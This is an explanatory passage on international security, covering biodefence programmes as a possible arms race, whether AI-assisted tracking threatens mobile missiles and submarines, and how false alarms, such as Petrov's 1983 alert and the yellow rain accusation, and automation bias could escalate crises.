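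The United States is the most explicit about rivals. The Secretary of Defense ordered a biodefence review in 2021 because of COVID-19, but the review, published in 2023, named China and Russia among the threats. According to Pandora Report's *Future-Proofing Biosecurity* (2026), a commission set up by Congress to study biotechnology warned in April 2025 that China was taking the lead and called for $15 billion over five years. That money would go to biotechnology in general, and Congress has not simply adopted the figure. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) lists "an AI-fueled biotechnology arms race" among its ethical concerns, so at least some US advisers have considered how the build-up might look to other countries.

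China and Russia publish less about their military work. Both describe it as defensive and have accused the United States of hiding weapons research. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported that satellite images showed large new buildings at Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian military site that had been part of the Soviet weapons programme. Experts who studied the images saw signs of high-containment laboratories. Russia says the site works on defence. The images can't confirm or disprove this, because the purpose of biological research is generally hard to judge.

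Britain gives the most detail about its defensive programme, though still not much. The UK government's *New world-leading lab to be built at secretive UK research site*, from June 2026, announced £580 million over four years for the infrastructure of Dstl, its defence research laboratory. Part of this will pay for a new laboratory for biological threats at Porton Down, though some headlines wrongly gave the whole sum to the new laboratory. According to UK Defence Journal's *New Porton Down lab to counter biological threats*, the Defence Investment Plan says the new laboratory will allow research into protecting Britain and its NATO allies.

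The same announcement would give a suspicious reader in Moscow plenty of reasons to worry. It credits Dstl with "find and strike" systems for faster battlefield decisions and with trials of a laser weapon, so the organisation that will run the defensive laboratory also develops weapons. Porton Down was the centre of Britain's chemical and biological weapons programme, which the government closed in the 1950s. The UK government's *The Truth About Porton Down* says that much of the site's current work is secret and that this has inevitably led to myths.

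The EU is the least threatening of the five. It has no army and is mostly building stockpiles, health institutions and detectors, though its member states have their own armies and laboratories.

### Reaction to rivals, or reasons at home?

All five expanded their biological defences after 2020. COVID-19 explains the timing at least as well as an arms race does, since each could have been responding to the pandemic rather than to the others.

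Britain's laboratory projects are a good example of domestic motives. Defra's *Greater security delivered for the British people*, which announced a £1 billion animal-health centre in Surrey in June 2025, says that the government inherited laboratories in poor condition. It mostly discusses avian flu, foot-and-mouth disease and African swine fever, though it also mentions threats from hostile nations. Warsight's *Project Andromeda* (2026) says that many buildings at Porton Down are ageing too. A firm won the contract for a feasibility study in 2022, but the concept design is due to start only in the financial year 2027–28, and a government that believed it was in a race would presumably move faster.

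Industrial policy also plays a part. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, links the AI Biosecurity Lab to Britain's wish to stay relevant in AI while it lags behind the United States and China on the most advanced models. This competition is for companies and influence rather than weapons.

Rivals influence some of these decisions. Russia's use of the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury in 2018 is part of the British government's case for Porton Down, and the Pentagon's review names its adversaries. But neither shows two sides responding to each other, as they would in an arms race. Better evidence would be internal papers that justify a project by citing a rival's laboratory, or spending that repeatedly follows the other side's announcements. Such papers are mostly secret, and the publicly known timing fits a combination of the pandemic, old buildings and hostile neighbours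 about as well as it fits an arms race.

A new laboratory can alarm a rival even if a state built it for purely domestic reasons, such as replacing a building with a leaking roof, because the rival sees the laboratory but not the reasons for it.

### Defences that deter

NATO's argument that good protection discourages attackers is known as deterrence by denial. If an attack has a 60% chance of achieving something the attacker values at 10, and the effort and retaliation amount to a loss of 4, the attack is worth 2 on average. Vaccines, detectors and prepared hospitals that cut the chance of success to 30% reduce that value to minus 1, so a sensible attacker would not attack.

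The ability to identify an attacker also deters attacks, because the attacker has to fear punishment. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list a forensic laboratory network that improves "deterrence and attribution" among the successes of the national strategy. Such a network can threaten only a state that has attacked, so in principle it should not worry a peaceful one.

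The argument also fits the objection of Cross and Carus. If states avoid biological weapons because the weapons are not much use, good defences make them even less useful. In the game, a defence that reduces the harm of being unarmed when a rival arms can also make a state more willing to trust. If the payoff for being the only one to show restraint rises from 0 to 1, a state needs only a 50% chance that its rival will restrain itself. The state whose confidence fell to 64% when it found the secret laboratory would then no longer arm.

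The same defence can have the opposite effect on the rival. A state that has vaccinated its whole army against a rare organism could release it with less risk to itself, so the rival would have more to fear from being unarmed. If the rival's payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to minus 1, it must be 75% confident, instead of 67%, that the other state will hold back before it does the same. Jervis argued more generally that a state that would suffer little if cooperation broke down gives others few guarantees of its good behaviour. He thought a state should ideally be hard for a cheating rival to hurt but still have a lot to lose from a long conflict.

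How much a defensive programme alarms rivals therefore depends on the kind of defence. Wastewater monitoring, hospital beds and antibiotics for civilians help a state survive an attack but do very little to help it launch one. Vaccines for troops against an organism that nobody expects to meet naturally are more worrying, though sharing the vaccine with other countries would remove most of the advantage. AI that speeds up vaccine design could reassure or worry rivals, depending on who gets the results. Software that searches for mobile missile launchers, by contrast, could directly help an attack on a rival's nuclear forces.

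Nobody has shown how much defences have deterred biological attacks. States have hardly ever used biological weapons, but that could also be because the weapons are useless. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds only limited rigorous discussion of how to make biological weapons unattractive to states, compared with the large literature on nuclear deterrence. An enemy may also respond to a vaccine against one organism by choosing another, which is one reason for interest in methods that can respond to any organism.

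Deterrence by denial also works only if the attacker knows about the defence, so a secret vaccine can't discourage an attack, even if it would save lives after one. Greater openness can help governments convince enemies that an attack would fail and neighbours that the work is harmless, but the details can also reveal gaps in the defence. Britain has so far announced the total funding for Dstl's infrastructure and said very little about what will happen inside the new laboratory at Porton Down. Rivals can therefore see that something large is coming, but they don't know enough about it to be deterred or reassured.

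## What happens to nuclear deterrence when forces are easier to find

Biological laboratories alarm rivals because outsiders can see so little of them, but nuclear forces raise the opposite worry. A state whose missiles are easy to find could lose them all in one attack, along with its ability to retaliate, known as second-strike capability.

AI may make missiles easier to find by speeding up the search through satellite images, radar echoes and underwater sound. Specialists disagree about how much this matters, partly because finding a missile is only one of several things an attacker has to do.

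### How hiding protects a nuclear force

Military planners have relied on three ways to protect nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They can harden the weapons, for instance by putting missiles in reinforced silos. They can also hide them, or have so many, of such different kinds, that some will probably survive.

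Silos are visible in satellite images, so they rely on thick concrete and large numbers to survive an attack, while submarines and mobile launchers rely on hiding. A missile submarine can stay underwater for months, and one boat may carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. A mobile launcher is a heavy lorry that carries a missile and can leave its base for a forest or a tunnel. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that China and Russia have these launchers, while the United States, Britain and France do not.

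Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Strategists call the extreme case, in which the attacker destroys the whole arsenal, a "splendid first strike". The analyst Nikita Lalwani said in a March 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that this would require pinpointing every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. According to AI Frontiers, the attacker would also have to stop the victim from launching on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed.

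### From a sensor to a strike

To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to detect it, identify it, keep track of it, pass its location to a weapon and strike before it moves away. AI helps with all of these steps, but with some more than others.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picking faint signals out of noise | Whether a sensor covers the area at all; cloud and darkness for cameras, seawater for nearly everything |
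| Identify | Distinguishing a launcher from a lorry | Blurred images and convincing decoys |
| Track | Linking separate sightings, predicting routes | Gaps between satellite passes, tunnels and forests |
| Pass on the location | Sorting reports and sending them to the right unit | Jammed or damaged radio links, and people who must approve the attack |
| Strike in time | Matching weapons to targets | Distance, the weapon's speed and the number of weapons |

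Suppose a launcher can drive in any direction at 60 km/h, analysts need 20 minutes to recognise it in an image, and a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. When the missile arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 35 km of where it was photographed. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, covering that circle takes at least 136 warheads. If AI cuts the analysis to a few seconds, the circle's radius shrinks to 15 km, and about 25 warheads might cover it.

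That is a big improvement, but speeding up the software further would add almost nothing, because the missile still takes 15 minutes to arrive. Against 100 launchers the attacker would need 2,500 warheads. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side to deploy 1,550. Real launchers often keep to roads and drive more slowly than assumed here, which makes the attacker's job easier. A weapon that could be redirected in flight would make it easier still.

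### One hundred launchers

If the attacker destroys each of $n$ launchers with probability $p$, and each result is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is

$$p^n$$

and the average number of survivors is $n(1-p)$. With 100 launchers and a $p$ of 0.9, ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them is about 0.003%. At 0.99, one survives on average and the chance rises to about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a $p$ of about 0.999.

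Even a 0.9 chance of destroying each launcher is hard to achieve, because all five steps must succeed. If each step works 98% of the time, the combined probability is about 0.9. If AI made one step perfect, the chance of destroying all 100 launchers would rise from 0.004% to 0.03%. With three perfect steps, it would still be under 2%.

Independence is a poor assumption, though, because one set of satellites may track all the launchers. If the defender jams those satellites, the attacker loses sight of many launchers at once. In each row of the next table, ten launchers survive on average, and only the way the failures occur differs.

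| How failures occur | Chance that no launcher survives | Chance that more than half survive |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each launcher | 0.003% | Almost none |
| Mostly together | 33% | 10% |
| All together | 90% | 10% |

The middle row shows a case in which the tracking system works nine times in ten. The attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 when the system works and 0.09 when it fails.

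Shared failures therefore make both total success and complete disaster for the attacker much more likely than the simple formula suggests. They also cap the chance of total success. If the attacker improved its tracking until $p$ was 0.9999 whenever the system worked, it would have a 99% chance of total success if failures were independent, but only 89% with a one in ten risk of shared failure. Improving its performance against individual launchers can't raise that cap. The attacker would have to remove the cause of the shared failure, which it might not discover until it attacks.

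A defender's launchers can also share a weakness. For example, a stolen map of hiding places could expose all of them at once. The largest nuclear powers keep a triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers partly because a method that finds one kind probably won't find the others.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) gives the best-known version of the argument that nuclear forces are becoming less able to survive an attack. Lieber and Press had already been questioning the stability of mutual deterrence for more than ten years (Ludvik, 2017, *Article Review 88*), so the argument is older than today's AI.

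Their strongest evidence is the improvement in accuracy. They calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. Better navigation and guidance have since raised that to about 90%. If two warheads were fired at each of 200 silos, about 166 silos would survive at the old rate and two at the new one, assuming the warheads' failures were independent. Hardening has clearly lost much of its value, but AI has little to do with this result because silos don't move.

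They also argue that better sensors are making nuclear forces harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors, and it processes and transmits their data much faster. The Belfer Center brief gives no probability for finding a mobile launcher today, and it accepts that doing so remains a major challenge. This evidence of a trend is weaker than the calculation for silos.

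Three years later, FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about AI and related technologies, describing a growing ability to attack other states' nuclear forces, even mobile ones.

Lieber and Press expect strong states to be able to keep survivable forces, while weaker states with small arsenals struggle to do so. They advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. They acknowledge that this could set off arms races but think such races are nearly inevitable, because the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also the basis of modern conventional war. They are probably right about the sensors, but restraint may still be worthwhile, because a government can choose whether to buy enough weapons to strike the targets its sensors find.

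### Mobile missiles in 2026

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, is the most detailed public test of the claim about launchers. MacDonald designed fleets of radar satellites, which work through cloud and at night, and simulated how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position and how many weapons it would take to cover the area where the launcher could be, much as in the example above. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

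Satellites have become cheaper since then, and AI reduces the work of reading their data, so the price estimate may now be too high. His other finding should last longer, because defenders can benefit from countermeasures however little the satellites cost. He identified several that were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to upset strategic stability by exposing launchers.

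MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, later combined radar with other sensors and criticised the existing literature for assuming that defenders operate their launchers badly. This assumption makes a large difference, because a machine-learning program can learn a route that a crew drives every Tuesday but cannot find a pattern in routes chosen at random.

*AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is pessimistic. It points out that concealment has always been cheaper than hardening, so a state that relied on concealment has the most to lose if hidden launchers can be found. The post starts from Lieber and Press's argument and offers no measurements of its own to answer MacDonald's point about countermeasures.

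Satellites can also be attacked. Burdette (2025) examines whether American satellites could withstand Chinese attacks and still support a defence of Taiwan, and notes that, according to conventional wisdom, the attacker in space has an overwhelming advantage. If that is even partly true, China could blind some of the satellites that track its launchers, although doing so in a crisis might look like the first move in a nuclear war.

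Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison during peacetime, according to Pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. This favours the attacker, because a surprise attack would target bases at known locations and require hardly any tracking. Tracking becomes the main problem only after the defender has sent its launchers into the field, which it will do if it sees a crisis coming.

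### Submarines and the ocean

Seawater absorbs radio waves and light, so radar satellites and cameras can't follow a submarine at depth. Searchers mostly listen for submarines instead, which is hard because modern missile submarines are very quiet and the sea is full of noise from ships, waves and animals. Layers of water at different temperatures also bend sound, so a microphone may miss a submarine that is fairly close.

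Better software can pick fainter sounds out of the noise, which could greatly reduce the number of sensors needed to find a submarine. Suppose a submarine patrols an area of 5 million square kilometres, and an underwater sensor can hear it from 20 km away. Covering the whole area takes about 4,000 sensors. If AI doubles the range to 40 km, each sensor covers four times the area, and about 1,000 are enough. The country searching for the submarine would still have to put the sensors in place, power them and get their signals ashore, ideally in secret. And if the submarine is quieter than the sea around it, the range may not double.

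The Cold War record is a reason not to assume that submarines will always be hard to find. During some periods, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center brief. Those boats were noisy by modern standards, and many had to pass through a few narrow stretches of sea to reach open water.

The same argument is weaker when applied to American forces. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. If these submarines remain hidden, the United States has a secure deterrent whatever happens to its silos.

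Outsiders can't tell how easy nuclear forces are to find in 2026. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in a report for NTI on commercial technology and nuclear security, list new and expanded vulnerabilities of nuclear forces first among the risks, but navies don't publish how often they find one another's submarines. A navy that could find them reliably would keep quiet so that its rival didn't change tactics, and one that couldn't might also keep quiet to leave its rival uncertain.

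The survival of a submarine force depends as much on how many boats are at sea as on how quiet they are. Britain and France each usually have one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy with a 90% chance of finding each boat would have a 90% chance of finding all of them. Against five boats at sea, the chance would be 59%. By the same formula, 100 launchers gain a lot of protection from their number, but a small submarine force gains very little, so its safety depends almost entirely on how hard each boat is to find.

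### An attack that nobody can rehearse

The political scientist James Fearon makes the broadest reply in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers. He assumes AI far beyond anything in use, including systems that exceed human intelligence, but still doubts that a disarming strike could be reliable against a rival that has prepared for one.

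He argues mainly that nobody can test a first strike. Engineers can measure how often an air traffic system fails, and repair it, because it runs every day, but a first strike would happen only once. It would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people that had never carried out such an attack together, against an enemy trying to disrupt it. Simulations, and any AI forecast built on them, would rest on assumptions that only the real attack could check.

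Fearon adds that defenders can respond by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, hiding warheads or finding ways to deliver them without missiles. If 100 launchers travel among 400 decoys and the attacker can't tell them apart, it has to destroy all 500. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist for the stronger claim that combining all the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible for any computer. Fearon is right to treat this as a separate argument, because a problem that is intractable in general can still be solvable in an easy case, such as when all of an enemy's launchers are in their garages.

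Uncertainty about whether a first strike would destroy every weapon deters attack because retaliation would be so terrible. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, NIDS, describes an optimistic school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack, since a small chance that one weapon survives may be enough. A 37% chance of destroying every launcher leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives. Few leaders would accept that risk in peacetime, and most would probably refuse even a 10% risk. They might judge differently if they were convinced that the other side was about to strike anyway.

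An attacker with missile defences doesn't have to destroy every launcher if it can shoot down the few missiles that survive. According to Pimpale, the current American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If ten missiles survived and the United States fired four interceptors at each, it would have about a 66% chance of stopping them all, assuming that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently and that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys. With 20 surviving missiles and two interceptors fired at each, the chance would be about 1%.

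President Trump ordered a much larger shield in January 2025, now called the Golden Dome, which may include interceptors in orbit. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that such a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, which would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars and need continual replacement as they fell out of orbit. They judge that Russia and China could easily produce effective countermeasures and that the project would encourage destabilising responses. If so, the shield could lead rivals to arm without protecting the United States.

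### When a state believes that others can find its weapons

Deterrence depends on what leaders believe, and they may never learn how well a rival's tracking works. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were technically impossible, because a government that feared one might attack first. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) describes a similar risk that arises because leaders have difficulty assessing AI's effect on the military balance.

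Building more weapons is a less drastic response. Suppose a government wants ten launchers to survive an attack, on average. If it thinks its rival can destroy each one with probability 0.9, it needs 100. If it concludes from an intelligence report that AI has raised this probability to 0.95, it needs 200, and at 0.99 it needs 1,000. It would order the same number even if the report were wrong. If it went from 100 launchers to 200, its rival might want more weapons to aim at the new ones, turning a security dilemma into an arms race.

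Lieber told Inside Science that a state whose arsenal becomes more vulnerable may stockpile more weapons and spread them across more places. Some Americans already reason this way about US forces. Armed Forces Press (2025), a commentary site, suggests that if submarines become easier to detect, the United States could deploy mobile missiles on land and add missile defences at home. Its only evidence about detection is a magazine article, but Russia and China would have to respond to the new missiles even if the evidence behind them was weak.

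Dispersing launchers costs less than building new weapons, and makes them harder to hit than if they stayed in a garage. But launchers in the field are also more exposed to accidents and theft, and a rival that sees them leave may think an attack is coming.

Launching on warning needs no extra missiles and makes the search for silos largely pointless, since the silos would be empty when the warheads arrived. But it leaves leaders little time to decide. Postol (2022) calculates that Russian leaders would have only about seven or eight minutes after their radars detected an attack by American submarine missiles, which he puts at between a quarter and a third of the warning time that American leaders have. In those minutes officers would have to check the signal, reach the president, get a decision and transmit the order, so a false alarm could be catastrophic.

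Conventional war could make these fears worse. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, expect that deterring nuclear use during conventional wars will be much harder than most analysts think. A submarine hunt or an air raid on radar stations may have a purely conventional purpose, but a government that is losing launchers and sensors can't be sure of that.

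### Surveillance that makes surprise harder

Better surveillance can also reassure rival states. A state planning a nuclear attack might first send more submarines to sea, move its bombers and take its leaders to shelters. Rivals with good satellites and quick analysis would be more likely to notice these preparations. They could also see when no such preparations were under way, which may be more useful during a crisis.

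Shaw and colleagues write that new commercial technology could increase confidence in warnings and make arms competition more stable. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, many experts who worry about AI in nuclear systems accept that it could improve early warning and awareness of what a rival is doing. CNA adds that AI could make nuclear forces more survivable, for example by planning launchers' routes around satellite passes.

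The same image can reassure a government and help it plan an attack. A photograph of 40 launchers in their garrison shows the government that took it that the launchers aren't preparing to fire, but also gives it 40 targets. The state that owns the launchers is more exposed, and gets no reassurance in return unless it has comparable satellites. Surveillance is therefore most likely to steady relations between states that can watch each other about equally well and whose submarines remain hidden.

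### Do China's and Russia's choices come from this fear?

China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimated that China had roughly 410 warheads in 2023, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, cite an earlier Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

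Long before the current wave of AI, Chinese specialists worried that their country's nuclear missiles might not survive an attack. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Li (2007) concluded that China's DF-31 mobile missiles were not certain to survive a nuclear attack because the American arsenal was so large. He doubted that a proposed American radar satellite system could track them persistently. Li was one academic, so his study is evidence of concern among experts rather than of a government decision.

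China's nuclear buildup fits a fear of counterforce better than a fear of surveillance in particular. Since about 2020 it has dug more than 300 new silos, which commercial satellites can photograph. Their value lies in their number, since an attacker who sent two warheads to each would use more than 600. The Pentagon also reports that China is developing early-warning satellites and radars that would let it launch on warning, so that missiles in silos at known positions could be fired before an attack reached them. But China would build many of the same things if it wanted equal status with the United States or more freedom to act over Taiwan. It has not explained its plans in enough detail for outsiders to distinguish these motives.

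Some Russian weapons are more clearly a response to missile defence. Fearon writes that American missile defences, and the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them, appear to have contributed to Russia's work on weapons that such defences can't stop. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Vladimir Putin presented several of these weapons in 2018 as an answer to American defences. Russia's option to launch on warning dates from the Cold War, when neither side had much AI.

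China and Russia have plausibly reacted to American counterforce and defences, and Russia's reaction is fairly well documented. Nobody has traced a Chinese or Russian weapon to fear of AI-assisted tracking, but that fear may shape what the two countries buy next, particularly if American officials advertise what their software can do.

### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and provided for inspections. It expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the two countries' long-range forces. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do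 nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. The two countries still carry out several older measures to reduce nuclear risks, according to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*.

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in late September that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Washington wants China to join any agreement, while Moscow wants to count British and French weapons. France has said it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

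On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no arms-control negotiations and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals.

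Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that the United States, Russia and China pledge to stay at or below the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All three are already under it, so none would have to scrap anything, and satellites can count the launchers. He concedes that the rules fit China awkwardly, especially its empty silos, and that a cap on launchers would not stop China from catching up in warheads. He wants to buy time before the United States and Russia start building in response to China.

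Lieber and Press object to treaties that cut only nuclear weapons, because they leave an attacker fewer targets while the sensors, interceptors and conventional missiles aimed at those targets can go on improving. The objection is weaker against Lewis's pledge, which would not cut any weapons and would leave China room to add launchers. But the pledge would not limit tracking satellites or missile defences either, so a government that feared losing its 700 launchers to them would still have a reason to want more.

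## How false alarms and false accusations could escalate a crisis

A government that fears losing its launchers has good reason to take every warning seriously, including false ones. But a false alarm can't start a war by itself, because people first have to interpret it, decide who is responsible, advise a leader and carry out an order. They can stop at any of these points, and AI can give them more or fewer chances to do so.

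### How doubt disappears on the way up

Suppose a detector near a tense border signals a poisonous gas. Analysts see a 60% chance that the gas is a chemical weapon rather than smoke from a factory fire. If it is a weapon, they see a 60% chance that somebody released it on purpose, and if somebody did, a 70% chance that the neighbouring state was behind it. Each judgement is more likely right than wrong, so a summary could easily read "probable chemical attack by the neighbouring state". The chance that all three are right is

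$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \approx 25\%$$

Officials lost doubts in this way over Iraq, and a language model can do the same. It can also keep the three numbers separate and put the 25% at the top of the page if its users ask.

| Step | How AI could make things worse | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Mistakes something harmless for a threat because its training data had nothing like it | Compares the reading with a different kind of sensor |
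| Assessment | Produces a confident summary without the doubts | Lists other explanations and what nobody has checked yet |
| Attribution | Picks the most similar suspect on its list, even if the culprit isn't on it | Shows which claims come from the same source |
| Advice | Offers a short menu of forceful options | Drafts milder options and questions to ask first |
| Response | Speeds up targeting, leaving less time for checks | Gets protective orders out quickly, leaving more time for other decisions |

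Soldiers can put on masks within seconds of a gas alarm and take them off if it was false. No one has to name a culprit that day. Waiting is harder after a nuclear warning, because a government that doesn't respond until the missiles land may lose the weapons it would have used to retaliate.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites watched American missile fields for launches. They were meant to give leaders a few extra minutes to decide how to react, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). On 26 September 1983 the system reported one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to alert his superiors, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). Petrov had about ten minutes, according to the website Russia Matters, and he judged the alarm false. The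 satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rockets.

According to the magazine Physics Today, Petrov later said his main reason for judging the alarm false was the small number of missiles. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which was more reliable and would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

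Stanislav Petrov's main reason for suspecting a false alarm was strong, because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with only a handful of missiles, while half of all system faults would look like that. A report of five missiles would then multiply the odds of a fault, relative to a real attack, by 50. The later reports added little evidence of an attack because they came from the same satellites and had the same cause as the first.

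Human checking worked that night because Petrov knew from his own work how far to trust the warning system. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs. An officer who had only learned to operate the screen might have been less willing to dismiss the alarm. This is a single case, known largely from Petrov's own account, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed the alarm on.

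The Soviet Union later reduced the risk of false alarms from reflected sunlight by cross-checking with a satellite in a different orbit. Software is good at this kind of check, and it could also calculate when the sun's angle is likely to cause reflections. But engineers have to know about a fault before they can write a check for it, and a program trained on past launches would have had no examples of this fault.

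### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described illness and deaths after aircraft released a yellow substance, which became known as yellow rain. Haig's physical evidence then was one leaf and stem sample from Cambodia, in which a university laboratory in Minnesota had found the toxins.

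The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues proposed that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The spots were full of pollen, and many of the grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them. In Thailand in 1984, yellow droppings fell on members of the team from wild bees flying too high to see easily.

Other laboratories mostly failed to repeat the toxin result. US Army chemists and British government scientists each tested dozens of samples without confirming it. American investigators who re-interviewed the refugees found that many had not seen an attack themselves or now gave a different account.

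Washington has not withdrawn the accusation, and a few researchers still think that some refugees were attacked with chemicals of some kind. Bee droppings can explain the spots, but they don't explain every death in the war zone. However, the samples have proved to be weak evidence for Haig's specific charge.

Time pressure can't explain this mistake, because no missiles were in the air and the government could have waited for a second laboratory, or for samples from places where nobody had reported an attack. Instead it collected most of the evidence after making the accusation, when a retraction would have been embarrassing. The Reagan administration also wanted to resume making chemical weapons, which it did in 1987. Alleged Soviet use helped its case, although the Soviet stockpile was a bigger part of the argument.

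As with Iraq, an AI summary would have depended on what officials asked for. If they had asked what was missing, it might have mentioned the lack of comparison samples. A careful reviewer could have done that too. Meselson's team did much of this work without AI, and their difficulty was getting the government to change its mind.

### Do people follow a machine's advice?

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy deserves, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its good advice. Both have led to deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Automation bias played a part in 2003, when two accidents with Patriot missiles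 killed three people, partly because the automated identification failed and crews were used to leaving the automatic settings on (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*).

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Over ten rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the researchers then offered advice, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let the person change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

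People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20% of its recommendations, those with a moderate background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. Trust in AI therefore seems to rise with a little familiarity and then fall with more. The differences are modest, and changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. These figures are adjusted for differences in skill at the task, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The unadjusted figures, 3.9%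 and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Giving more weight to a thoroughly tested adviser is sensible, provided that the description is true.

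The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. This figure probably includes many people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it, because the number of rounds counted is close to the total in which the AI gave any advice.

The comparison between cadets and the public also has weaknesses. The two surveys were three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. In practice rounds, the public was right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets were right 77% of the time. Training could plausibly explain the cadets' better judgement, but the experiment can't establish that it does.

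Neither experiment closely resembles Petrov's situation, because the advice in them was often wrong, and people quickly learn to be careful with unreliable advice. A warning system might be right, or silent, for ten years, and its operators get less practice at doubting it as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines of varying accuracy.

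### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But government staff could still use language models to write the assessments and options that leaders read. Several teams have therefore tested what models choose when they play the role of leaders.

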